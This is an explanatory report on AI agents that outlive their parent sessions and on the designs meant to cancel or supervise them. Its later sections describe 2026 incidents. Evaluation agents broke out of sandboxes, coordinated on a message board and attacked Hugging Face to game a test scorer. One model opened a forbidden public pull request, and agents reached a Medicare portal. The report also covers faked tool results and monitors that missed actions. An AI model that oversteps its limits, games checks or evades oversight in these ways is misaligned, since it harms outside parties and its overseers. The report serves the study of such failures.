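A forgotten agent that finished its work on Friday evening is now an inert process, but one that has been rerunning the tests all weekend has cost as much as an orphan would have in the same loop. Albergotti's $500 Codex agent was close to the second case, since its user and machine were known and no parent had crashed.

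The line is harder to draw when the agent chooses to continue. Flux deliberately wrote its cron job to run indefinitely, but the researcher had asked for a conversation and the owner hadn't asked for anything. If that counts as detached, any agent can turn its leftover processes into detached work just by launching them that way. It makes more sense to require that a person chose or approved the continuation. The forgotten Friday session passes that test, because the user initially wanted it to run unattended. The cron job and Ash's two scripts don't, even though the agent that created them was still running and could have removed them.

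## How a parent is meant to stop its children, and where this fails

A user who forgets a background session on Friday can still stop it on Monday, because Claude Code keeps a record of the session and offers a way to end it. Orphaned subagents usually lack the record, the way to end them, or both. Cancellation is the signal a user, parent or framework sends to stop running work. To end a whole tree of agents, the signal has to pass through every program in the chain.

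### From the stop button to the last process

Suppose a user stops the six-point code review while one subagent has a test server running and another has handed a long job to a provider's servers. To end everything, the framework has to work down the tree:

1. It stops the parent's loop by abandoning the current model call and starting no more turns. Otherwise the parent could launch replacements for the subagents it is about to lose.
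2. It stops each subagent's loop in the same way, including any subagents further down.
3. It signals the processes that the agents started. It normally asks a process to exit, allows a short grace period for saving work, and then sends a signal that no process can refuse.
4. It sends a cancellation request over the network for each remote task.
5. It waits until every child has ended.

Waiting for the children to stop matters because a request to stop usually takes effect only when the receiving program next checks for one. If a framework reports "stopped" as soon as it has sent the requests, that status may be wrong for several seconds, or permanently if a child never checks.

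| What goes wrong | What stays behind |
|---|---|
| The framework crashes, or the user force-quits it, before cleanup | Separate processes and remote tasks, while loops inside the program end with it |
| A tool process is in a different process group from the one the framework signals | That process and anything it starts |
| The cancellation request never reaches the provider, or the provider can't act on it | A remote agent that may still be using tokens |
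| The framework's list of children is incomplete | Whatever the list omits |
| A process is killed before it has finished stopping its own children | Those children |

On Linux and macOS, every process belongs to a process group, and one signal can reach a whole group. When a user presses Ctrl+C, the terminal signals the foreground group. A framework may put each command in its own group so that it can end the command and everything the command started. Ctrl+C then no longer reaches the command directly, and the framework has to pass the signal on. If the framework signals only the shell that launched the command, the shell can exit and leave the command running. This may be why the `sleep 300` test survived Cursor's stop button.

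After a crash, something outside the program has to clean up. One option is to run the agent and its tools in a container, an isolated environment that the operating system can shut down as a unit.

Codex left MCP servers running because its cleanup code never ran. According to Vaughan, this code signals a server's process group, waits briefly and then kills whatever remains. It runs only when no part of the program still refers to the connection, and finished subagent sessions never released their references. One issue in Codex's bug tracker proposed a single background program per user to manage these servers, with process groups that would let one signal end a whole subtree.

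The framework also needs to keep its own list of children, because the model's record can disappear. Claude can name its subagents and message them by name. Anthropic notes that when a user restarts Claude Code and resumes a session, names from before the last compaction (when the framework shortened the conversation) no longer work. The subagent's identifier still works, and the user can find it in a file on disk.

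### Tasks that can't outlive their block

Programmers had to deal with lost background tasks long before AI agents existed. In February 2016, Martin Sústrik proposed "structured concurrency" on his blog, 250bpm. His rule is that if task A launches task B, B can't keep running after A ends. He compares a task to a local variable, which disappears when the function that created it ends. A function's caller then doesn't need to know how many tasks the function launched, because none can still be running when it returns.

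If a child is still running when its parent finishes its own work, the parent can wait for it or cancel it. Sústrik combined the two, because a child in an infinite loop would keep the parent waiting forever, while immediate cancellation could cut off a child that is sending its last data. In his version, the parent closes the channel through which it gives the child work, so an idle child exits at once. A busy child gets a grace period and is cancelled if it hasn't finished by then.

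If a task gives its child a grace period of 1,000 milliseconds and is then given only 500 milliseconds to finish itself, Sústrik's rule shortens the child's grace period so that the child ends first. Otherwise the child would outlive its parent, or the parent would overrun its own deadline. The grace periods of sibling tasks also have to run at the same time, because a parent that gave each of 1,000 children 30 seconds in turn could need more than eight hours to shut down.

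Nathaniel J. Smith built a similar rule into Trio, a Python library, and argued for it in *Notes on structured concurrency* (2018). In Trio, a task can start others only inside a "nursery", a block of code that doesn't end until every task in it has ended. A cancelled task stops at its next checkpoint and runs its cleanup code, and the nursery stays open until that cleanup is done.

If one task in a nursery fails with an unhandled error, Trio by default cancels the others, waits for them and passes the error to the parent. In the code review, one reviewer's crash would end the other five and waste the tokens they had already used. Smith's design lets programmers write their own kind of nursery with a different rule, such as restarting the failed task.

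Some tasks are supposed to outlive the function that starts them. *Discussion*, a thread on Trio's forum about Smith's article, gives the example of a web forum that records a visit after sending the page. *Structured Concurrency Kickoff*, a post on the same forum, points out that a web server couldn't work properly if each connection had to end in the same pass of the loop that accepted it. Smith's solution is to pass the function a nursery that belongs to a longer-lived part of the program. The new task can then outlive the function but not the nursery, and anyone reading the code can see where the nursery was passed in.

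This is a useful model for detached agents because a task that outlives its parent still has an owner. A launcher could similarly be required to name the session, user or service that will own the agent next.

A parent that waits for all its children may never finish. *What is Strict Structured Concurrency?* (Lowell, 2026) gives the example of a function that fetches a user's details while a background task displays a spinning icon. If the function must wait for every child, it never returns, because the icon never stops spinning. Lowell's stricter version of structured concurrency ends background tasks automatically once the main work is done. An agent that starts a test server and waits for it to finish has the same problem, because the server runs until something stops it.

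Structured concurrency also covers only tasks that the library manages. Ending a Trio task doesn't stop a separate process or remote agent it launched unless the task's cleanup code does so. Force-killing the Python program skips that cleanup code.

### Supervisors that restart what they start

Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone systems, uses supervisors, which are processes that only start, monitor, restart and stop other processes. A supervisor can manage other supervisors, forming a tree. When a supervisor shuts down, it normally stops its children one at a time, in the reverse of the order in which it started them.

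By default, an Erlang/OTP supervisor gives an ordinary worker five seconds to exit before killing it, and gives a child that is itself a supervisor unlimited time, according to the *supervisor* reference manual. If a developer sets a deadline for a child supervisor, that child may detach from its own children and then be killed before it has ended them, which leaves the grandchildren running. An ordinary worker with no deadline can block the shutdown of the whole tree if its cleanup never finishes.

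In any system that stops nested work, a parent may leave orphans if it stops waiting for its children, or hang if it waits indefinitely. Sústrik's shortened grace periods avoid this problem only if every task responds promptly to cancellation. An agent can help by cancelling its children before doing its own cleanup.

Restarting an agent needs more care than restarting a telephone call. Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour* lists three options: restart a child whenever it ends (the default), only when it ends abnormally, or never. To prevent endless crashing, a supervisor stops restarting its children if they exceed a set limit, by default one restart in five seconds.

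This limit would not catch an agent that keeps restarting after it finishes. Under the default settings, the supervisor would restart a one-minute task each time the agent finished it, and the restarts would be too far apart to reach the limit. At the 25 cents per agent assumed earlier, the 1,440 runs in a day would cost $360. An agent with a single task should restart only after a failure, if at all, and should have a limit on its total attempts.

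If an Erlang supervisor dies and another replaces it, the new one starts only the children on the developer's fixed list, not those added while the program was running. Subagents would almost always be added during the run, because a model decides then how many to launch. The replacement supervisor would therefore have no record of which work was unfinished unless the framework had saved one elsewhere.

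### Choosing a child's fate in advance

A workflow engine is a service that runs long jobs and records their progress on a server, so that another machine can continue a job after a crash. Temporal is one such engine. When one of its workflows launches another, the developer can choose what happens to the child when the parent ends. Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* gives three options:

- **Terminate**, the default, ends the child by force.
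- **Request Cancel** asks the child to stop, which gives it a chance to clean up.
- **Abandon** leaves the child running.

The developer can choose a different policy for each child. The same policy applies whether the parent succeeded, failed or timed out, according to an answer in *Parent and child workflow close policy*, a thread on Temporal's forum. So a developer who wants a child to continue after the parent succeeds but stop after it fails has to write that logic separately. While the parent is running, Temporal uses cancellation scopes, which resemble Trio's nurseries. Cancelling a scope cancels the child workflows inside it.

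Cadence's *Child Workflows* describes the same three options in another workflow engine, again with termination as the default. AWS's workflow service also offers them, and applies the chosen policy if someone terminates the parent or the parent times out.

For agents, the main advantage is that the record of parents and children survives a crash of the parent's machine. Abandon is also an explicit choice, so it is far easier to tell a deliberately detached agent from an orphan than it would be from a list of processes. But Temporal's policy applies only to child workflows. If an agent inside a workflow uses its shell to start a server or another copy of Codex, Temporal doesn't record the new process as a child.

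| Design | What it guarantees | How work can continue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured concurrency | No task outlives its block | Start it in a longer-lived block | One task that won't stop blocks its parent |
| Erlang supervision | A supervisor stops its children when it shuts down, and can restart those that crash | Put it under a longer-lived supervisor | A deadline can leave grandchildren running, and restarts can repeat paid work |
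| Temporal's parent close policy | The engine applies the chosen policy when the parent ends | Choose Abandon | The developer has to make the right choice in advance |

### How far agent software has adopted these designs

Claude Code partly follows structured concurrency. In an interactive terminal session, a subagent that launches background subagents waits for their results before it finishes. When a script or another program runs Claude Code with no one at the terminal, a subagent waits only for its foreground children. A background child that outlasts its parent reports to the main conversation instead. This resembles Smith's longer-lived nursery, since the child gets a new place to deliver its work.

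Anthropic also says that if a subagent's definition includes its own MCP servers, Claude Code disconnects these helper processes when the last agent using them finishes.

Stopping a subagent in Claude Code ends its current run but doesn't delete its conversation. If Claude stopped the subagent, a later message from Claude or from another subagent with access to the messaging tool can restart it in the background. If the user stopped it, Claude Code rejects later messages from Claude and tells Claude that the agent was cancelled, unless the user resumes the subagent first. Pressing Escape when a background subagent asks for permission rejects only that tool call, and the subagent keeps running.

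A user can also move foreground work to the background while trying to redirect a subagent. If the subagent is waiting for a shell command when the user sends it an urgent message with Ctrl+Enter, Claude Code keeps the command running in the background. This is sensible for a slow test, but the subagent then has to keep track of the command or wait for its notification.

OpenAI's 2023 paper on governing agentic systems recommended interruptibility, the ability to turn an agent off. Codex now has several of the controls this requires, including a tool for closing a subagent, a panel that stops all running subagents and a shared token budget that aborts every thread. These controls work only on agents that Codex tracks, so they don't stop copies of Codex launched from the command line.

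Remote protocols mostly let a client request a stop, similar to Temporal's Request Cancel. In the 2025 versions of MCP, a client could send a cancellation notice, but the server could ignore it if the work couldn't be cancelled. Servers were also not supposed to treat a lost connection as a cancellation. This protects long jobs from brief network failures, but it means that a client's crash doesn't stop the job. A2A, a protocol that Google introduced for communication between agents, similarly had a method for cancelling a task but didn't guarantee that it would work. MCP was revised in July 2026, so some of its details may have changed.

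Neither protocol's cancellation method gives a remote task a parent close policy. The simplest remedy is a lease, under which the remote task runs only while the caller keeps renewing it. If the caller crashes, the renewals stop and the task ends after a few minutes. A task meant to outlive its caller would need a longer lease and a named owner to renew it.

### An agent system built on supervised processes

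*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that applies Erlang's approach to AI agents. It has a central loop and seven specialist agents, including a researcher, a programmer and a writer. Each specialist is a supervised process with its own conversation, tools and turn limit. By default, the turn limits range from five to ten, and delegation can go three levels deep.

Springdrift also adds a short status report to its main agent's prompt before each cycle, listing every active delegation with its progress in turns, token use and elapsed time. The agent therefore doesn't have to call a tool to check on its subagents, unlike the Relux Works parent, which spent 173 turns doing so.

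Six of the seven specialists restart whenever their process ends. The seventh, which inspects the system's own logs, restarts only after an abnormal exit. Always restarting is presumably less dangerous here than in the one-minute example, because a specialist process handles tasks that the central loop sends it. But restarting a process is a separate decision from repeating its interrupted task, and a framework needs a limit on how often it repeats a task.

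Brady ran Springdrift for 23 days, of which 19 were operating days. Supervision handled 714 model timeouts, about 38 per operating day, and several subagent crashes without manual intervention. This is good evidence that supervision helps an agent system recover from frequent small failures. It is weaker evidence about cancellation, since a crashed process has already stopped. A test of cancellation would stop a parent while its children were working and then count the processes, remote tasks and model calls that remained. The figures also come from the system's developer and cover one installation with one user.

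Even Springdrift has work that continues after its cycle ends. A separate process writes a record of each cycle in the background, and a scheduler and an email checker can start new cycles without the user. Supervision doesn't stop these processes when a conversation ends, but it gives them a known place in the system.

### Rights that outlast the process

Many of the credentials agents use, including API keys, are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has them. Killing a subagent doesn't cancel its credentials, so if it gave its key to a script, the script can still use that key.

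Permissions inside a framework can also outlast the agent that needed them. When a background subagent in Claude Code asks for permission, the user can grant it for the rest of the session. The grant then applies to the whole session, including the main conversation, and stays in force after the subagent finishes.

A user who can't find an orphan can revoke the key it uses to call its model, which prevents it from choosing further actions. This also stops every other job that uses the key, and it doesn't end commands that are already running. A short-lived credential has a similar effect automatically. If a token expires after an hour and only the parent can renew it, an orphan loses access within an hour after its parent exits.

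Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined how well current agent software limits the rights that pass from one agent to another. By their standard, an agent must be unable to exceed the authority it was given even if an attacker fully controls its model. Their eight requirements include permissions that can only become narrower as they pass down the tree, short-lived credentials, fast revocation and checks that don't depend on the model's judgment.

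They ran a real LangGraph workflow in which a script replaced the model and requested tools outside its task. They also inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and analyzed MCP's July 2026 authorization specification.

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements by default. A subagent can use any tool and credential that the developer has given it, whatever its task, unless the developer adds restrictions. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system. Developers therefore have to supply the authorization layer themselves, and the result doesn't measure how many real applications lack one.

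MCP did somewhat better. It provides short-lived tokens and ties each one to a particular server, so it can't be reused at another. It doesn't narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another. The paper is inconsistent about whether MCP supports revocation, the requirement most relevant to stopping an orphan. Its comparison of frameworks lists partial support, but its comparison of standards lists none.

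Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program that checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent making it. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a short-lived token with narrower permissions. Revoking a token also invalidates any tokens derived from it, so a user could cut off a parent and all its descendants without knowing how many there were. The broker withstood 11 attacks on its design, including an attempt to use a token derived from a revoked one.

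In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised subagent could reach an average of 1.5 of the 8,100 possible actions, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one unrestricted credential. The gap is this large because an unrestricted credential permits every action by definition. More importantly, the researchers haven't connected the broker to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents' access.

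Although the study concerns attackers, an orphan caused by an ordinary bug has the same access as a hijacked subagent with the same credentials. The orphan is less likely to do deliberate damage, but it could still repeat a payment or overwrite a file. A broker would help only where the service checks credentials. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools with no authentication, which leaves no credential to revoke.

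## Agents that acted outside their assigned task while they still had an owner

An escape is a fault in which an agent acts outside the task or environment that its owner gave it, whether or not its parent is still running. It differs from orphaning because an orphan may still be following its instructions exactly. The owner of an escaped agent may be watching the run and able to stop it, but not know that it needs stopping. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one such case as actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

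These faults can overlap. For example, the unverified Codex run with 826 child tasks would count as both runaway spawning and an escape if the agent deleted its own logs.

Four incidents from 2026 fit the definition. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, another OpenAI model posted its work publicly on GitHub, OpenAI agents accessed a Medicare portal, and Anthropic's models escaped evaluations that the company had misconfigured. The incidents can be compared by what launched the agents, which configuration fault was present, how much the agents' own choices mattered, how long the owner took to notice, and what stopped the agents.

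### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access, and had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure everything the models could do.

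OpenAI also gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) refers to "thousands" of agents, which is too loose. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report gives no count but that the company called METR's figure accurate.

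OpenAI's researchers launched tens of thousands of agents in several batches, starting on July 7, and gave each one its own task, sandbox and budget. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. The number of agents on the board jumped when new batches started on July 10 and 11, so the growth came from people launching agents rather than from runaway spawning.

The agents formed a hierarchy anyway. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts to others. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled had received work that traced back to this agent. No framework had recorded these relationships. OpenAI's software treated the agents as unrelated runs, so ending that coordinating agent would not have sent a cancellation to the agents working for it.

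The per-agent budgets didn't limit the project as a whole either. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer became the coordinator. Each agent stopped when it reached its limit, but its findings stayed on the board for later agents to use. The same gap appears when an evaluator restarts a capped agent with a fresh turn count.

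### Impossible tasks and a shared server

Two features of the setup made the escape more likely.

Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in its version of the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's developers estimated that 30–40% of targets were impossible. Because that is higher than the share no model had solved, either the estimate is too high or models got some of their correct answers in unintended ways.

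The agents also shared a server for downloading software packages. OpenAI had given many workloads the same login for it, and the server didn't hide users' activity from each other. Agents could therefore leave messages for each other without breaking into anything, and in May they did so during training. After a breach of the server in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it and removed the shared login from new runs. Agents were leaving messages on the new server by July 8. They had to exploit flaws in the software, some of them previously unknown, to reach the internet from there and later Hugging Face's systems.

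OpenAI had intended neither the impossible tasks nor the message board. They are ordinary mistakes of the kind that any large testing system contains.

### What the agents chose to do

The investigators found strong evidence that the agents knew the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. A few held back, including one that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious and another that kept going but decided not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines.

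Most of them were looking for information about the program that scored the test. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to get the answer to any task without solving it. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and the attack was largely an attempt to get around that check. OpenAI hadn't implemented it, so submitting the answer would have been enough to pass.

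The agents could have done all this without intending to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents recognized a limit and crossed it, which an orphaned test server can't do.

The investigators' conclusions about the agents' motives call for some caution. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and about 5% of the participating agents ran on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and it often interpreted the agents' behavior too charitably. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, though every example the investigators found was a small test. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable, because the investigators could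 trace nearly every message to the agent that wrote it.

### How long it took OpenAI to notice

OpenAI knew the evaluations were running and could have ended them at any time. Its alerts also worked several times before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents in training runs left each other messages and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this around May 26 |
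| June 27 | An alert flagged suspicious network activity | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run could continue |
| July 4–5 | Agents' activity overloaded the package server, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | None |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 |
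| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | The two companies compared stolen credentials | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

The July 19 alert came eleven and a half days after the agents regained internet access. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face about nine days after the first successful intrusion and 23 days after the June alert. Staff had seen the message board by the start of July, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about it, or didn't grasp its significance, when they approved the restart. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed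 several warning signs and failed to act on them.

How long it took depends on who had to notice. A monitoring tool detected the problem in June, and a few engineers understood part of it within hours, but nobody who both understood all of it and had the authority to end the tests acted before July 19.

OpenAI has since extended a system that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble. It claims the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about cheating, but OpenAI made this judgment after it knew the details of the incident. Staff also have to act on an alert, and new rules require them to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule might have changed the outcome on June 27.

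### What stopped the attack, and what it left behind

The attack was over before OpenAI intervened. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, since the agents hadn't discussed any shared deadline, but they don't know which one. Hugging Face then locked out the rest.

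OpenAI's shutdown took several steps. Staff stopped the active tests on July 19 and blocked new ones the next day. By July 23 they had reported ending all work that used the family of experimental models behind most of the attack. On July 29 they found and shut down one more version of the model, which had little traffic. They had missed it earlier, much as a parent agent with an incomplete list of its children can miss some when shutting them down. OpenAI is now building a tool that can stop evaluations by type across all of its systems.

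OpenAI doesn't report any agent that kept calling a model after its run had ended. It and the investigators do describe other leftovers.

Some agents left scripts in their sandboxes to report on the scoring program, which started only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. A few of these scripts sent messages back to the board, which gave agents that were still running information that no single agent could have collected about its own test. The scripts were orphans in the narrow sense, as the agents had intended. They called no model and probably lasted only as long as the sandbox.

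Agents also placed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Any agent able to supply a command could use the script, including one launched long after the agent that installed it had finished. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created on OpenAI's systems and shut down six groups of containers that models had started.

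The most troublesome leftover was key material that agents had stolen on July 13 and left in readable storage. On July 19, agents running on a different experimental model found it and used it to regain administrator access to the package server. Ending every agent on July 13 would therefore not have ended the danger, just as killing an orphaned subagent doesn't revoke its API key. Wijk and colleagues also saw signs that a later group of agents rediscovered the board after July 13 and adopted its conventions.

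### A result posted in the wrong place

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller escape. During limited internal use, OpenAI asked a model built for very long tasks to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the result only to the company's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions call for a pull request, a public proposal to change the project's code. The model followed the contest's instructions and got around its sandbox to open one.

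The configuration fault was the pair of conflicting instructions, combined with an undiscovered weakness in the sandbox that the model found in about an hour. Earlier models given the same conflicting instructions gave up on the pull request, so it was the new model's persistence that turned a harmless confusion into an escape. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which may have contributed, although it doesn't link that finding to this case.

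OpenAI says it "quickly" closed the pull request but doesn't say how long that took or who noticed it. After this and similar incidents, it paused access to the model, and later restored limited access with a monitor that reviews a session as a whole and can pause it. OpenAI doesn't mention any process left running.

The result couldn't be recalled because other contestants had already seen the pull request. Six successive records, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. One of them came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. This seems to have caused no harm, but closing the page would have been just as late if the model had published a customer's data.

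When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations with the new monitor, the monitor missed a few actions that OpenAI considered minor. Two of them involve faults covered earlier. In one, the model launched a second copy of Codex from the command line with looser settings than it needed, which resembles the user's bug report about subagents started outside the normal tool. In the other, the model tried to clear several stuck processes by killing every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out, but if it had worked, it would also have killed any unrelated processes running under the same permissions.

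### Medicare and Anthropic's evaluations

The other two cases are less well documented. On June 18, OpenAI agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the US public health insurance program, but OpenAI didn't learn of this until August. The delay was at least 44 days, compared with about nine for the intrusion at Hugging Face. The dates show that agents can have an owner who doesn't learn of their escape for weeks, but they don't show whether a configuration error played a part.

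In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed first and published its findings, which OpenAI could compare with its own logs. If an agent only reads a page, the page's owner may have nothing to report.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's first public statement about Hugging Face, that its own models had reached outside systems during evaluations it had misconfigured. The company cited the configuration error as part of its explanation. If evaluators tell an agent to attack a practice target but mistakenly connect it to a real network, the agent may attack a real system while doing what it understands to be its job.

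### Whether a configuration error was enough

| Case | Ordinary error | Was it necessary? | Was it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Impossible tasks, and a server that let isolated agents communicate | Probably, for an attack of this size | No |
| GitHub | Conflicting instructions | Probably | No |
| Medicare portal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Misconfigured test environments | Yes, on Anthropic's description | Possibly |

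The shared login wasn't necessary for the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had already removed it. The impossible tasks are more likely to have been necessary. Agents with solvable tasks had much less reason to look for another way to pass, and they account for very little of the discussion on the board. Without a way to communicate, single agents might still have broken out, as two did independently on July 9, but 700 of them wouldn't have worked on one target.

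Neither fault was enough on its own. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly, about 4,400 of them had a task that no model has ever solved. Only about 1,200 agents used the board, so most of those with unsolved tasks never joined. The models' abilities mattered too, because an agent that can't exploit an unknown flaw stays in its sandbox however hard its task is.

OpenAI has run the closest thing to a controlled test. It measured how often a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym, using either the sparse instructions from its research or the instructions and software it gives customers. The rate could be more than a hundred times lower with the customer setup. The experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its products are safer than its research models. But an effect of that size suggests that this configuration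 choice mattered about as much as anything in the tasks.

Configuration errors and agents' choices are also harder to separate than the table implies. Some training tasks were broken in the same way as the ones in the test, and agents sometimes completed them by breaking into parts of the system they weren't supposed to touch. Training rewarded these successes, which made the behavior more common. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased over one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. Some of the persistence that turned a faulty test into an intrusion in July therefore came from faulty training tasks months earlier.

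In the GitHub case, a conflict that was harmless with one model led to an escape with the next, though nobody had made a new mistake. The people who had written the instructions had no reason to revisit them.

Anthropic's case may be the exception. If a configuration is bad enough, an agent can do damage just by following its instructions. Whether this happened in any of Anthropic's evaluations depends on whether the models had evidence that the systems they reached were real, and on what they did after seeing it.

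## Whether an ordinary bug could start ungoverned agent activity

A setup error in Anthropic's evaluations may have been enough to send agents into other people's systems, but Anthropic had started those agents and could end the tests. Agents would be ungoverned if an error also left no responsible person who both knew of them and could stop them.

The claim that an ordinary bug could start ungoverned agent activity has a weak version and a strong one, and the strong one is far more serious. In the weak version, a bug leaves agents running for a time without anyone knowing. In the strong version, a bug starts agents that sustain themselves, so the activity outlasts the run that began it and perhaps the account that paid for it. An orphaned subagent that works unnoticed all weekend and then reaches its account's usage limit would be an example of the weak version only.

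The full argument has five premises:

1. Bugs leave processes running after their parents have gone.
2. Some of these processes are agents that still call a model.
3. Their credentials still work, and somebody still pays for the computing.
4. Nobody notices them, or nobody who notices can stop them.
5. They renew, restart or copy themselves without instructions to do so.

The weak claim requires the first four conditions to be true together for a few hours or days. The strong claim requires all five, and the payments and the lack of attention must continue for as long as the agents keep running.

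### Leftover agents that still call a model

Users of Codex, Claude Code and Cursor have found so many leftover processes that the first premise isn't in doubt. The second premise is that leftover agents keep calling a model, and none of these users recorded one doing so.

Such agents very probably exist, though. A subagent that runs as a separate process calls the model provider directly, so it can keep working if its parent crashes mid-job. If orphans last about as long as the production sessions cited earlier, most finish before anybody could look for them, and a few work for many hours.

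Scheduled jobs can go on for much longer, even without a crash. *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* (tianpan.co, 2026), a practitioner's essay, argues that the recurring jobs agents create for users will pile up. Someone who asks for a weekly task expects to keep wanting it, so if the agent asks when it should end, they will probably say to leave it running, and the agent will accept that. The job may still be running years later, without ever failing noticeably enough for anyone to investigate. The essay explains that "no individual job is anyone's job to delete".

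Such a job starts as a detached agent with an owner, and gradually becomes ungoverned as the owner changes teams or forgets about it. The fault is a missing end date, which is an ordinary software bug.

### Credentials that outlive the interest in an agent

A forgotten agent can do little without working credentials. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) describes Arrakis Security's analysis of thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run in 60 days, and 44% hadn't in 180 days, yet they kept their credentials and connections. About 19% of agents used keys or tokens that never expired. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says nobody removes an unused agent because "in most companies nobody owns it".

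The Arrakis figures support the premise about credentials, since agents seem to keep their access for months after people stop using them. They aren't evidence of ungoverned activity, because a dormant agent isn't doing anything. Arrakis is also a vendor describing its own customers, and some of the agents it counted as dormant may run once a quarter.

A mistake could also start these agents. About a quarter of the dormant ones, or roughly one enabled agent in five, would start on receiving an unsigned webhook from outside the company. A webhook is a web address that triggers an action when another program sends it a request, and "unsigned" means that the agent can't verify the sender. Help Net Security presents this as a security weakness, but a legitimate outside service that resends its notifications after an error would start the agent too. Some agents accepted the same request more than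 once, so each repeat could begin another unrequested run.

### Whether anybody notices

ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* describes a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Labs, part of the security company Salt Security. Only 12.5% could consistently trace an agent's path from its first instruction to the outcome. More than six in ten thought they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what an agent had done the day before.

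Respondents were better able to stop an agent than to find one. Only 17.5% could stop one automatically, but most of the others could step in by hand or take the application offline. Not knowing about an agent is therefore probably a more common problem than being unable to stop it. Salt Security sells products for this problem, and a survey of opinions can't show how many agents are running unnoticed.

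Outsiders have found public traces of agents that they couldn't attribute to anyone. In September 2026, Reuters described thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers then searched for other sites using the agents' odd names and the phrases they often used. The volunteers found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were only a few posts, and many had not been independently confirmed. Most of the newly found sites had no known link to any company.

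OpenAI apparently didn't know about all of its own agents' activity, though a company could know about activity that the public can't trace. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI was still notifying outside organizations in late September, and had contacted more than 100 where its models might have bypassed security controls or affected websites. Some agents had changed public wiki pages, but the posts don't show that any agent was still running when the volunteers found them.

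Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the year's incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, tests by Anthropic and Meta had internet access by accident, and the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately turned it on. In his view, nobody was monitoring the agents in any of these cases.

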